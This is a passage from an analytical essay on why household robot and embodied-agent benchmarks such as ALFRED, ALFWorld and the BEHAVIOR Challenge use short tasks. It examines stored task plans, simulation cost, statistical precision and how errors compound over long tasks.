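| Human time, by remote control | 6.6 minutes in 2025, 5.9 in 2026 | Not part of the test |
| High-level commands | At least 6 and 16 in two activities from the original paper | About 10 |
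| Sub-goals | Typically 5 to 10 distinct skills in 2025 | 7.5 on average |
| Carry-over to the next task | None | None |

The first row is 352 seconds multiplied by 30 commands a second. Each command contains 23 numbers, which set the robot's wheels, torso, arms and grippers. Much of this length comes from travel. Qu and colleagues found that moving from place to place takes up a third of the frames in the 2025 demonstrations, and picking things up another quarter.

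The sub-goal figures are the least certain. Qu and colleagues count distinct skills, so "pick up" counts once even if a robot picks up six toys, and the true number of stages can be well above ten. Even so, BEHAVIOR tasks have about 200 times as many low-level steps as ALFRED tasks but far fewer than 200 times as many sub-goals, since that would mean about 1,500 sub-goals in six minutes.

These reports do not measure how much time passes between when a robot sees something and when it needs that information, but the second-place system in 2026 gives some indication. Its main model received the current camera images and two earlier sets, covering two seconds. A separate component estimated progress from up to eight seconds of images and about half a minute of readings from the robot's body. With these inputs and a stage number, the robot completed 41% of its runs, so those runs did not require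 a detailed visual record of the previous several minutes, though some of the failed runs may have.

### Failures of grasping and failures of planning

Li and colleagues came closest to separating planning failures from execution failures when they tried CollectTrash on a real robot. In 27 runs, a person chose every operation, so the plan was as good as it could be. The robot still succeeded in about 22% of them, and grasping accounted for around 40% of the failures. When the trained agent chose the operations, the robot failed all 26 runs. Wrong choices of operation made up 44% of those failures. Li and colleagues attribute these wrong choices to differences between real and simulated camera images.

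In simulation, by contrast, "pick" always held on to the object, and most failures came from choosing the wrong operation. The share of failures that appear to come from planning therefore depends partly on how much of the physical work the designers have removed.

The 2025 competition required the robot to do the physical work. The Robot Learning Collective labelled the failures on 15 of the competition's 50 tasks, and cautions that the labels are subjective. Missed grasps were common enough that the team added a rule to handle them. The robot would close its gripper on nothing and carry on, because the demonstrations, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *call for participation* describes as clean and near-optimal, contained no examples of someone missing and trying again. The rule opened the gripper whenever it closed completely, and the robot began to retry.

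The team usually found one tricky step in the tasks that the robot never completed. Often the step needed very precise handling, which even the human operators rarely got right. In other cases, the robot had to follow a careful sequence that was slightly beyond its ability. Failures of planning or memory are most likely to appear in those sequences, but the team doesn't say how many such sequences there were.

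The team also concluded that a task's duration was not a fundamental obstacle. Longer tasks have more steps, which makes full success less likely even if no single step is harder. If a robot gets each step right 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes 60%. A low success rate on a long task can result entirely from occasional manipulation errors.

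Poor vision was another cause of failure. Comet's success rate at turning on a radio rose from 30% to 60% when the team gave the robot sharper camera images. A separate track in 2025 gave robots access to the exact position of any object in the simulator, but its best entry completed only 5.2% of the hidden runs. This is weak evidence that knowing object positions isn't enough, since stronger teams may have entered the other track.

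Many failures in 2026 also came from unreliability. He and colleagues took the best result for each starting arrangement from all their past evaluations and got a success rate of 79.5%, about twice that of any single evaluation. They call this an optimistic upper bound because it combines different versions of the system and counts every lucky run. Even so, a robot that sometimes finishes a task from a given start is unlikely to lack the plan entirely.

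*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tested what better reasoning adds. Its system combines a model that controls the robot's movements with a second layer that checks progress, diagnoses failures and suggests corrections. On the public test, the movement model alone completed 40.6% of runs, and adding the second layer raised this to 45.4%. The corrections change how the robot moves as well as what it tries next, so the gain reflects both better movements and better decisions.

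An experiment with a real robot making coffee separates the two more clearly. It tested retries after the robot had failed at either of two steps that involved handling the filter. Repeating the same attempt worked in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. With an add-on that adjusted the robot's movements using the history of the attempt, retries worked in 94 and 82. The decision to retry was the same with and without the add-on, so the improvement came from moving differently, helped by a short memory of what had just gone wrong.

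## Why were the tasks kept short?

ALFRED's designers thought they were making household tasks longer, so they gave no reasons for keeping them short. It is also unclear whether limited resources kept tasks short, because most benchmark papers give no comparable figures for money, working hours or computing time, according to *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu et al., 2026), a survey of how researchers build these tests. Most of the reasons below are therefore inferences from what the designers built.

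### Early models finished almost nothing

A test can't rank agents that all score zero, a problem known as a floor effect. ALFRED came close to it, and its sub-goal scores suggest what longer tasks would have done. To test a single sub-goal, Shridhar and colleagues replayed the demonstration up to that point and then let the model take over. In familiar rooms, their best model scored 51% at going to the right place, 32% at picking up the right object and 81% at putting it down. Multiplying these scores along a chore gives a rough prediction for the whole chore. For examining an object under a lamp:

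go × pick up × go × switch on = 0.51 × 0.32 × 0.51 × 1.00 ≈ 8.3%

| Type of chore | Sub-goals | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine under a lamp | 4 | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| Move one object | 4 | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Cool and place | 6 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Heat and place | 6 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Clean and place | 6 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Stack and place | 7 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Move two objects | 8 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

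The predictions match the results more closely than the data and method justify. Each type had only about 117 test instructions on average, the sub-goal scores include a penalty for long paths, and the predictions ignore the slicing that some chores involve. Still, the pattern is clear enough. By the same arithmetic, the model would complete two heating chores in a row about 0.09% of the time.

Success rates can also stay at or near zero during training. *Mini-BEHAVIOR* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a simplified version of BEHAVIOR, rewarded a learning agent only when it finished a chore. After a million steps, the agent occasionally put a printer on a table and switched it on, but it never finished putting away dishes or washing pots and pans. When it was also rewarded for partial progress, it got some way through putting away the dishes but stayed near the start of washing the pots and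 pans.

Neither team says it kept tasks short to avoid a floor effect, so that motive is inferred. Shridhar and colleagues even presented their low scores as a sign of how much room there was to improve. Benchmarks can also avoid a floor effect by giving partial credit, which allowed the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge to rank teams that had never completed a task.

### Simulating a home is slow

Jin and colleagues state that complex benchmarks take a lot of computation to run, which slows development. Designers can reduce the computation for an episode by using fewer steps or by reducing the computation per step. Mini-BEHAVIOR and ALFWorld mainly reduced the computation per step.

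In ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues trained agents at 6.1 episodes per second in text and 0.9 in the visual simulator. The text version was faster because it needs no graphics or physics. At those speeds, the 50,000 episodes in their comparison take 2.3 hours in text and 15 in the simulator. They then tested the text-trained agent in the visual simulator, with object recognition and movement handled for it. In unseen rooms it completed 34.3% of tasks, against 23.1% for an agent trained in the simulator from the start. In familiar rooms it completed 27.1%, against 33.6%.

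Mini-BEHAVIOR replaces realistic physics with a grid of cells and three height levels. It runs at about 600 frames per second on an ordinary laptop, so a million steps take less than half an hour. The chores are still fairly long. Washing pots and pans involves more than ten objects and hundreds of actions, including finding a brush, soaking it and cleaning each item before putting it away.

The full BEHAVIOR simulator was far slower. *Accelerating the “ImageNet Moment” of Embodied AI*, from the developers of the robot-training system RLinf, reports a default time of 1,028.7 milliseconds per step, most of it spent running the simulator rather than the model. At that rate, an average activity from the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, with about 10,500 motor commands, would take three hours. A full evaluation of 2,000 runs would take 250 days if a team did them one at a time.

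By May 2026, the developers had cut the time to 41.2 milliseconds per step. They switched off displays and image types that the model didn't use, rendered only the frames the model used, and ran the simulator and the model partly in parallel. At that speed, the same activity would take about seven minutes. Researchers have cited slow simulation as a reason for building simpler simulators, but it is only an inference that it also led them to choose shorter chores.

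### Someone has to demonstrate the task

Agents that learn by imitation need example solutions, which become harder to produce as tasks get longer. Planning software generated the example solutions for ALFRED. If the software found no solution, or if any action failed when the simulated robot carried out the plan, Shridhar and colleagues abandoned the episode. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of failing. About 61% of 50-action demonstrations would run without a failure, but only 0.7% of 500-action ones would.

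Crowd workers then watched a video of each demonstration and wrote an instruction for every sub-goal, plus a summary of the goal. At $0.70 per annotation, the 25,743 annotations cost about $18,000, not including the cost of checking them. Doubling the number of sub-goals would have roughly doubled the amount of writing.

Longer tasks take more hours to demonstrate. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge needed about 1,950 hours of human demonstrations for tasks that take around six minutes each. The same number of hour-long demonstrations would take about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. Benchmark designers don't say they kept tasks short for this reason, but it is one of the more convincing inferences, because the hours rise in direct proportion to task length.

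Automation only partly solves the problem. Lai and colleagues point out that a language model can easily generate new tasks, but these may require an object that isn't in the room or a result that the simulator can't represent. Someone then has to find those errors, and a long task has more places where they can occur.

### A program can check the result

ALFRED and BEHAVIOR both check a list of facts at the end of an episode. The two papers explain how the check works but don't give it as a reason for short tasks, and a task's length has little to do with how easy it is to check. Shelving a hundred books could take an hour, yet a program can easily check that every book is on a shelf. Making a living room feel welcoming might take five minutes, but no simple list of facts defines success.

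Checking only the final state also misses the order of events. If someone wants the dishes washed before the cooking starts, a clean plate at the end doesn't show whether the agent washed it first. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) expresses goals in a form of temporal logic, which can require one fact to become true before another. A program can check such a goal against a record of the whole run, so automatic scoring doesn't have to be limited to the final state.

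### Many short runs give a tighter estimate

Suppose a team can afford 1,200 minutes of simulated robot time. If each episode lasts L minutes, the team can run 1,200 / L of them. With p again standing for the true success rate, the formula used earlier for ALFWorld's 134 games becomes:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) × L / 1,200)

The error grows with the square root of the episode length. For an agent that succeeds half the time at every length:

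| Episode length | Number of episodes | Standard error | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 1.4 points | 47% to 53% |
| 6 minutes | 200 | 3.5 points | 43% to 57% |
| 60 minutes | 20 | 11.2 points | 28% to 72% |

Partial credit recovers some of the lost precision. If each hour-long episode has 60 one-minute chores, each scored separately, the team still gets 1,200 scores. But chores in the same episode tend to succeed or fail together, since a robot that tips over early will fail everything that follows. If the correlation between their results is 0.1, the 1,200 scores give about as much precision as 1,200 / (1 + 59 × 0.1) ≈ 174 independent ones. The standard error is then 3.8 points, down from 11.2 but still well above 1.4.

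This trade-off already affects tests of software agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty partly to the small number of very long tasks and partly to the model already completing nearly all the tasks in the test.

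There is little sign that the designers of household benchmarks kept tasks short to measure success rates more precisely. ALFWorld's tasks are short, yet its unseen test set has only 134 games. *AgentSpec* uses a "lightweight" suite of just seven ALFRED tasks, one of each type, and limits each run to 200 steps. With one run per task, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of 19 percentage points. Short tasks make it cheaper to run enough trials for a precise estimate, but researchers may prefer to run fewer trials and save money.

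### A short task narrows down the fault

When an agent fails a one-stage task, there are few possible causes. In ALFRED's sub-goal tests, for example, one model in unseen rooms scored 89% at heating an object but only 21% at picking one up and 22% at going to the right place, so improving its heating would have helped very little.

Shridhar and colleagues say they added these tests because completing a whole task is hard, and they used the results to suggest what future models needed. Diagnosis is therefore a stated reason for testing short pieces, but not for making the whole task short, since they cut the pieces from full-length demonstrations.

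Li, Zhao and colleagues took a similar approach with 18 language models, arguing that a single success rate doesn't show which ability a model lacks. They separately tested turning an instruction into a formal goal, dividing the goal into sub-goals, choosing actions and predicting what each action would change. In each test, existing data or software did the rest. Many plans failed because they left out a necessary step, such as opening a closed container before taking something from it. Longer plans were also less likely to work, which a test of only very short plans would have missed.

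### The tests grew out of navigation

In Room-to-Room, the navigation test that preceded ALFRED, a route takes six steps on average, compared with 50 steps for a task in ALFRED. Shridhar and colleagues calculate that Room-to-Room's four possible moves give about 4,000 six-step sequences, so an agent acting at random might occasionally reach the goal. ALFRED's 12 possible actions give more than 10^53 sequences over 50 steps.

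The household benchmarks openly borrowed their division into familiar and unseen rooms, their path-weighted score and the design of their first models from navigation research. It is reasonable to infer that this history also influenced what counted as a long task.

Navigation was also becoming too easy. In PointNav, where an agent has 500 steps to reach a set of coordinates, the winning entry's success rate rose from 28% in 2020 to 96% in 2021, and the organisers retired the challenge. Adding objects to handle was an obvious way to make such tests harder. Deitke and colleagues, five of whom co-wrote ALFRED, explain that it leaves out the details of gripping to focus on high-level planning. This is a stated reason for making each step a large action, which means ALFRED's tasks take fewer steps than a real robot would need.

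### Which reasons still hold?

Weak models no longer explain why tests of high-level planning are short. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on software tasks with checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour estimate anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours is about 120 times as long as an average BEHAVIOR Challenge activity.

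A coding agent can reread its files and undo most mistakes, while a household agent can't see inside a closed drawer or unslice an apple. The METR result makes longer household planning tests worth running, but it doesn't predict how agents would score on them.

The need for demonstrations and the speed of simulation are also weaker reasons for keeping planning tests short. A general-purpose model can attempt ALFWorld without training on its demonstrations. The text simulator takes little compute to run, and the model may now use more.

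The need for automatic checking still limits which long tasks designers can use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. A household test lengthened only with easily checked chores could therefore overstate an agent's overall ability.

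For robots that control their own movements, most of the old reasons for keeping tasks short still apply. The winner of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 48% of its runs. At that rate, if each result were independent, it would complete ten such activities in a row about 0.06% of the time, which is again close to zero. Longer demonstrations would still need proportionally more human hours. Simulation has become much faster, but a physical simulator still needs far more computation per step than a text game.

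### The case for short tests

A stronger reason than cost for keeping tests short is that they can show which robot is better when long tests can't. Suppose one robot completes 80% of one-minute chores and another completes 85%. With 1,200 minutes of testing each, a short test would measure the five-point gap with a standard error of about 1.5 points, enough to identify the better robot fairly reliably. If the team instead used those minutes for 20 hour-long sequences of 60 chores that all had to succeed, and success on each chore were independent, both robots would almost certainly fail every sequence. The longer test would be more like a day's housework, but its results would give the team almost no information about which robot to use or how to improve it.

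Short tests may also predict performance on longer ones. On ALFRED, one model's sub-goal scores came close to predicting its full-task scores, so testing it on whole chores added little information. A laboratory with a small budget can run short tests repeatedly, find the weakest skill and check whether a change has fixed it.

The prediction depends on each part being about as hard within a long task as it is alone. ALFRED supports this only for chores of about four to eight sub-goals, and only with a model that usually failed to pick up the right object. When agents rarely fail at individual chores, more of the remaining failures may come from how one chore affects another, such as using the last clean pan for one dish when the next dish needs it. A test has to include both dishes to detect that mistake.

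## What can an agent skip when the task categories are fixed?

If designers know every kind of chore in advance, they can write the plans themselves and store them in the agent. The agent then only has to recognise which chore it has been given. Two of the leading ALFRED systems of 2021 and 2022 worked this way, and the benchmark's rules gave them full credit.

### How many kinds of task there are

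ALFRED has seven task types. An agent may have to move one object, move two, or put an object in a portable container and move both. It may have to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it somewhere, or examine an object under a lamp. Shridhar and colleagues built the tasks from 58 classes of object and 26 classes of receptacle (anything that holds objects, such as a shelf or a sink), using 2,685 combinations of task type, object, destination and room.

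ALFWorld keeps six of the types and drops the one with a portable container. Watch-and-Help has five activities: setting a table, putting away groceries, preparing a simple meal, washing dishes, and reading with a snack. Puig and colleagues built its goals from 30 predicates, such as "a plate is on the dinner table", and normally took all of a goal's predicates from one activity. *NOPA* (2023) introduced an online successor to Watch-and-Help, which also has five types of task.

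The BEHAVIOR Challenge publishes its whole task list, which had 50 activities in 2025 and 100 in 2026. Entrants get demonstrations of every activity on the list.

ALFRED varies the mix of task types, objects and places to keep an agent from doing well by ignoring the instruction and always performing a common chore. The paper's model without language input completed at most 0.2% of the test tasks. But an agent can still read the instruction just to find out which of the seven task types it has.

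### From an instruction to a stored plan

Min, Chaplot and colleagues (2021), in *FILM*, describe a system that does this. For the instruction "Drop a clean pan on the table", it works as follows:

1. **Classify the instruction.** A language model called BERT assigns it to one of the seven types, in this case "clean and place".
2. **Fill in the blanks.** Other copies of BERT identify the object (pan), the destination (table), whether the object needs slicing (no) and any portable container (none).
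3. **Run the stored plan.** Pick up the pan, put it in the sink, turn the tap on, turn it off, pick up the pan, put it on the table.

If the object needs slicing, the system adds three operations at the start: pick up a knife, slice the object, and put the knife in the sink. The potato chore is therefore "heat and place" with these three operations added.

The agent never has to work out that it should wash the pan before putting it away. It still has to map the room, search for the pan, steer around furniture and mark the right pixels in its camera image.

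Min and colleagues wrote the seven plans by hand in less than 20 minutes, after looking at seven training episodes. Those plans covered all of ALFRED's roughly 20,000 training episodes.

### What these systems scored

FILM completed 24.46% of the test tasks in unseen rooms when it received only the goal, compared with 16.29% for the previous best system. A year later, *Prompter* (Inoue and Ohashi, 2022) reused FILM's language component unchanged and improved how the agent moved and searched. Prompter completed 41.53% with only the goal and 45.32% when it also received step-by-step directions.

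Prompter scored higher on the public leaderboard than in the paper, but Inoue and Ohashi did not report the higher score because that run used knowledge they considered too specific to ALFRED. The version they reported still used the seven stored plans.

To find out how much the stored plans helped, Min and colleagues replaced them with a language model that wrote out the sequence of operations itself:

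| FILM on the validation tasks | Familiar rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| With stored plans | 24.63% | 20.10% |
| Without stored plans | 20.37% | 18.03% |

Each column covers about 820 tasks. If the results are independent, the drop is about twice its standard error in familiar rooms and about equal to its standard error in unseen rooms. Min and colleagues conclude that the stored plans helped only marginally.

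The experiment compared FILM using plans that people wrote by hand with FILM using plans that a model learned from examples. Those examples were ALFRED's own sequences of operations, which follow the same seven patterns as the handwritten plans, and the test tasks followed those patterns too. Because neither version faced a new kind of chore, the experiment doesn't show that FILM could plan without those patterns.

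A much smaller design choice mattered more in Prompter. When the system plotted a path, it added a margin around obstacles to allow for the robot's width. The correct margin was 20 centimetres. Reducing it to 10 centimetres, which Inoue and Ohashi say an earlier system had used by mistake, lowered success in the unseen validation rooms from 50.18% to 28.87%.

### What the score measures in that case

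Inoue and Ohashi also tested Prompter with perfect information about the instruction, about what its camera saw, and about both. For the instruction, this "perfect language" meant the right task type and the right words in the blanks.

| Prompter in unseen validation rooms | Full-task success |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 50.18% |
| Perfect language | 58.83% |
| Perfect vision | 69.79% |
| Perfect language and vision | 80.02% |

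The last row means that an agent can complete at least four-fifths of these tasks without deciding the order of any operations. For an agent that works this way, the ALFRED score mostly measures how well it recognises objects, interprets the instruction and moves around the room.

Prompter's stored plans did cause some failures. It fixes its sequence of operations at the start, so if the mug it needs is in a closed cupboard, it can't add a step to open the cupboard. This caused 13% of its failures, or about 6.5% of all its episodes. An agent that could revise its plan might complete some of those episodes, so ALFRED does reward replanning to some extent.

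FILM's results also show that the length of a stored plan can matter little. In unseen rooms, it completed 34% of the "clean and place" tasks, which take six operations, but only 16% of the "pick and place" tasks, which take two. Min and colleagues suggest that success depended largely on the first pick-up, which in turn depended on the room and the object's size and type.

Systems that do make their own plans got similar scores. In *OPEx*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 divide each instruction into sub-tasks and let the system request a new plan partway through. They also list results for EPA, an earlier system that used symbolic planning software.

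| System | Source of the plan | Success in unseen test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompter | Seven stored plans | 41.53% |
| OPEx | GPT-4, with worked examples | 41.27% |
| EPA | Symbolic planning software | 36.07% |

The table isn't a fair ranking of planning methods, because the systems also differ in vision and movement, and Shi and colleagues allowed OPEx more failed actions than FILM. Still, a reader couldn't tell from the last column alone which system had a stored plan.

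OPEx did need far fewer examples than FILM. GPT-4 drew on examples from 70 episodes, ten for each task type. When Shi and colleagues trained FILM on the same examples, it completed none of the unseen validation tasks, while OPEx completed 38%. FILM's plans took minutes to write, but the system needed far more data to learn to match people's instructions to them. OPEx's examples still covered all seven task types, so it wasn't planning for an unfamiliar kind of chore either. *HELPER-X* (2024) describes another language-model agent that works from examples, with just seven for ALFRED.

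ALFWorld's recent scores are open to the same doubt. Reinforcement learning raised one model's success rate from about 19% to 92%, but the training games cover the same six task types as the test games. The model may have become better at planning in general, or it may have learned six procedures. The test results don't show which happened, and a simple script with fixed procedures solves all 134 unseen test games.

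Some ALFWorld agents can also skip working out which actions are possible. The prompt in *STAPO* (2026) lists every action the game will currently accept, and the model picks one. When Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld, they tried training agents with such lists. The agents quickly overfitted (they fitted the training games too closely) and completed no tasks when they moved to the visual simulator.

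### What happens when people write the goals

ALFWorld normally generates its goals from two sentence patterns per task type. For heating, they are "put a hot [object] in [place]" and "heat some [object] and put it in [place]". Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent on these sentences and tested it in the visual simulator with goals that people wrote for ALFRED. The human-written goals contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns that are not in the patterns, such as "chill", "grab" and "rag".

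| Goals | Familiar rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| From sentence patterns | 19% | 10% |
| Written by people | 8% | 3% |

Success fell by more than half, even though the six task types stayed the same. This is good evidence that the agent depended on familiar wording, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle an unfamiliar chore.

It is also weak evidence about current agents, because this agent dates from 2020 and learned its task only from pattern sentences. A current language model can already interpret "chill" as "cool", so the gap would probably be much smaller today.

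ALFRED itself has always used instructions written by people. At least three crowd workers described each demonstration, and their descriptions could differ a lot. For one "clean and place" task, one worker asked for a clean rag on the top shelf of a rack, another wrote only "Clean a red cloth", and a third asked for a pink towel to be washed and returned to its shelf.

The workers disagree about the colour and what to call the object, and one leaves out the destination. This variety makes ALFRED harder. Misread instructions caused about a third of Prompter's failures, more than any other cause.

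However, the workers were describing videos of chores that already belonged to one of the seven types. An agent that knows the types can use them to fill in missing information. The instruction "Clean a red cloth" includes no step for putting the cloth anywhere, but every cleaning task in ALFRED ends with putting the object somewhere, so the agent knows it needs a destination.

### What happens when a goal mixes two activities

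Watch-and-Help instead varies how predicates are combined into goals. In its first test set, each goal is a new combination of predicates from a single activity. In its second, each goal combines two activities. Both sets use the same 30 predicates.

Puig and colleagues scored the helper Bob's inferences about the goal by precision (the share of the predicates he inferred that were correct) and recall (the share of the real predicates that he found):

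| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One activity | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Two activities | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Bob missed 4% of Alice's goal when it involved one activity and 36% when it combined two. This helps explain why the pair succeeded less often on the mixed goals than Alice did alone.

Bob's software had a separate detector for each predicate, so its design allowed it to report groceries and dishes together. Puig and colleagues conclude that the software had overfitted to the combinations in its training data. That is plausible, but mixed goals could also be harder to infer for other reasons, such as involving more objects.

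The failure was in working out the goal, not in planning how to reach it. Bob's planner searched for a sequence of sub-goals each time instead of using stored plans for whole activities, and it could have pursued a mixed goal if it had received the right one.

### The argument for free-form instructions

A free-form instruction is a request in ordinary language that doesn't come from a task template. The main argument for using them is that designers can't store a plan for a request they haven't anticipated, so the agent has to do more of the planning itself.

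Inoue and Ohashi criticise their own system, Prompter, on similar grounds. It cannot revise its plan, and it keeps only the names of objects, discarding details such as colour and location. Asked for the blue mug by the sink, it looks for any mug. They point out that this rarely lowers its score on ALFRED, because most of the benchmark's tasks accept any object of the right class. They recommend that future systems stop using stored plans.

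Min and colleagues recommend stored plans over training on annotated sequences of operations, because the plans take much less work to produce. But they say that general instruction-following needs a better way to turn instructions into plans, one that isn't limited to certain types of instruction.

Fixed goals are useful, though, because a program can check them exactly. With a request like "get the kitchen ready for my parents," two judges may disagree about whether the agent succeeded, so its score could depend on the judge as well as on what the agent did.

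However, a benchmark doesn't need a short list of chores to check results exactly. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 activities, each with a goal written in BDDL that a program can check. It is therefore a reasonable answer to the complaint that benchmarks test only a handful of task types.

But a longer list doesn't rule out stored plans. Min and colleagues wrote seven plans in 20 minutes. At that rate, a team could write 100 in about five hours and 1,000 in about 48. BEHAVIOR's activities are more complicated than ALFRED's, so their plans would take longer to write, and a robot would still have to carry them out. But a determined team could do this work, and AI agents can now do much of it, as they did for the winners of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge.

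### Wording, goals and plans

A benchmark can vary the words of an instruction, the agent's goal, or the structure of the plan needed to reach it. "Chill an apple" and "cool an apple" differ only in wording. Replacing the apple with a tomato changes the goal, but a stored plan with a blank for the object still works. If the fridge is full and the agent has to make space first, the plan needs new operations.

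| | Wording | Goals | Plan structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | More than 25,000 instructions written by people | At most 2,685, since the combinations also include the room | Seven patterns, with optional slicing |
| ALFWorld | Two sentence patterns per type | Similar to ALFRED, without slicing or portable containers | Six patterns |
| Watch-and-Help | None, because the helper watches a demonstration | Combinations of 30 predicates | Mostly the same few operations, repeated for each object |
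| BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026 | Little, because each activity has a fixed identity | 100 listed activities | Varies between activities, but teams can prepare for each one |

ALFRED's instructions vary a lot in wording, but its goals vary only a fair amount and its plans very little. More variety in wording wouldn't make the plans more varied. LongAct, a newer benchmark, supplies both detailed and concise instructions, which differ in wording and in how much of the plan the agent has to work out for itself.

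ALFRED's "unseen" tests don't fill the gap either. The rooms are new, but all seven types of task appear in training.

Designers could test new plan structures without giving up exact checking. Suppose the goal is a clean, hot mug on the table. ALFRED's program already checks whether objects are clean or hot, and where they are. But FILM has to choose one task type, so it would either wash the mug or heat it. An agent that can combine the two procedures would do both.

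## What do short tasks leave unmeasured about planning?

Over a long job, a household robot has to keep small errors from ruining the result and plan around chores that affect each other. Short tasks reveal little about either ability. A longer task always requires more reliability, but it is harder to plan only if its parts interact.

### How errors add up

If an agent completes each sub-goal with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing n sub-goals is:

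success over n sub-goals = p^n

ALFRED's data allow a rough check. Shridhar and colleagues scored their best model on eight kinds of sub-goal, and their tasks average 7.5 sub-goals. An earlier section multiplied the model's scores along each type of chore, but simple averages give a similar result.

| Rooms | Average sub-goal score | Predicted task success | Actual task success |
|---|---|---|---|
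| Familiar | 68% | 0.68^7.5 ≈ 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Unseen | 46% | 0.46^7.5 ≈ 0.3% | 0.0% |

In unseen rooms, the prediction is two or three successes in 821 attempts. A model with that success rate would still fail all 821 about 9% of the time.

The match is partly luck. The averages give walking and cooling equal weight, although a typical chore involves several walks and at most one use of the fridge. This model was poor at walking to the right place and good at cooling, so the averages overstate its chances. But the path penalty in the sub-goal scores understates how often the model succeeded. The calculation also assumes that every chore is of average length.

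The formula is more useful for comparing good agents. Suppose one agent completes 98% of sub-goals and another completes 99.8%:

| Sub-goals in the task | Agent at 98% | Agent at 99.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 86% | 99% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time:

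length = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives about 34 sub-goals for the first agent and 346 for the second. Cutting the error rate to a tenth increases the number of sub-goals about tenfold.

A short test with enough episodes can tell these two agents apart. But suppose the better agent's failure rate per sub-goal falls tenfold again, raising its success rate per sub-goal to 99.98%. Its score on a task of ALFRED's length rises from 98.5% to about 99.9%, which means completing fewer than two more of ALFWorld's 134 games. Over 100 sub-goals, its success rises from 82% to 98%. Anyone who used the robot for a day would notice this improvement, but it would barely change the score on a short test.

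### Errors that are not independent

The formula assumes that p stays constant, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. In their survey of language-model agents, Chen and colleagues report that real results fall both above and below the formula's predictions.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task that needs no planning. They gave language models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

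The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of each model's previous answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Very large models had almost no trouble with a long record if it was all correct, but they too did worse when it contained errors. The Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem.

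Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes also led to further mistakes in ALFWorld. If an agent has this weakness, a failed attempt to open a cupboard makes the next error more likely, so p^n overestimates its chance of completing the task. The formula underestimates that chance for an agent that can repair its mistakes.

Their experiment also shows that failing a long task isn't necessarily a failure of planning, because the models had the whole plan and still went wrong in carrying it out. *LEAD* (2026), which studies long chains of reasoning, cites other work that reached the same conclusion. Neither paper's main experiments involve a robot, but the conclusion also applies to a robot that has a plan for putting away 40 plates and loses track at the 23rd.

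### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Suppose an agent completes each sub-goal 95% of the time. It completes 50 in a row only about 8% of the time. Now suppose it notices every failure and tries once more, with the same chance of success. It fails a sub-goal only if both attempts fail:

success with one retry = 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9975

Its chance of completing all 50 rises to 88%. The benefit depends heavily on how often the agent notices that something has gone wrong:

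| Failures the agent notices | Success per sub-goal | Over 7.5 sub-goals | Over 50 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 68% | 8% |
| Half | 97.4% | 82% | 26% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 95% | 70% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% | 88% |

On a task of ALFRED's length, a perfect ability to notice failures adds 30 percentage points. On the longer task it adds 80.

This assumes that the failure did no damage and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A robot that has dropped and broken a glass can't pick it up and carry on. Retrying also does little if the cause of the failure is still there, which is why the coffee-making robot rarely succeeded by repeating the same movements.

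Strict limits on failures can hide an agent's ability to recover. ALFRED allows ten failed actions per run, and Yang and colleagues kept a similar rule in EB-ALFRED. A fixed limit becomes harsher as tasks get longer. An agent that fails one action in ten will usually stay within it on a 50-action task, but it will fail about 56 times while completing 500 successful actions. Even if it recovered every time, the rule would end almost every 500-action run early. The score would then record a failed run but not the ten recoveries before it. A limit that grew with task length would avoid this and could still stop a robot that kept driving into the same wall.

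There is some evidence that poor recovery lowers agents' scores even on fairly short tasks. Yang and colleagues examined 60 of GPT-4o's failures on EB-ALFRED. They classed 17% of the errors as failures to recognise an earlier mistake, 13% as decisions to stop before the task was finished, and 23% as missing steps.

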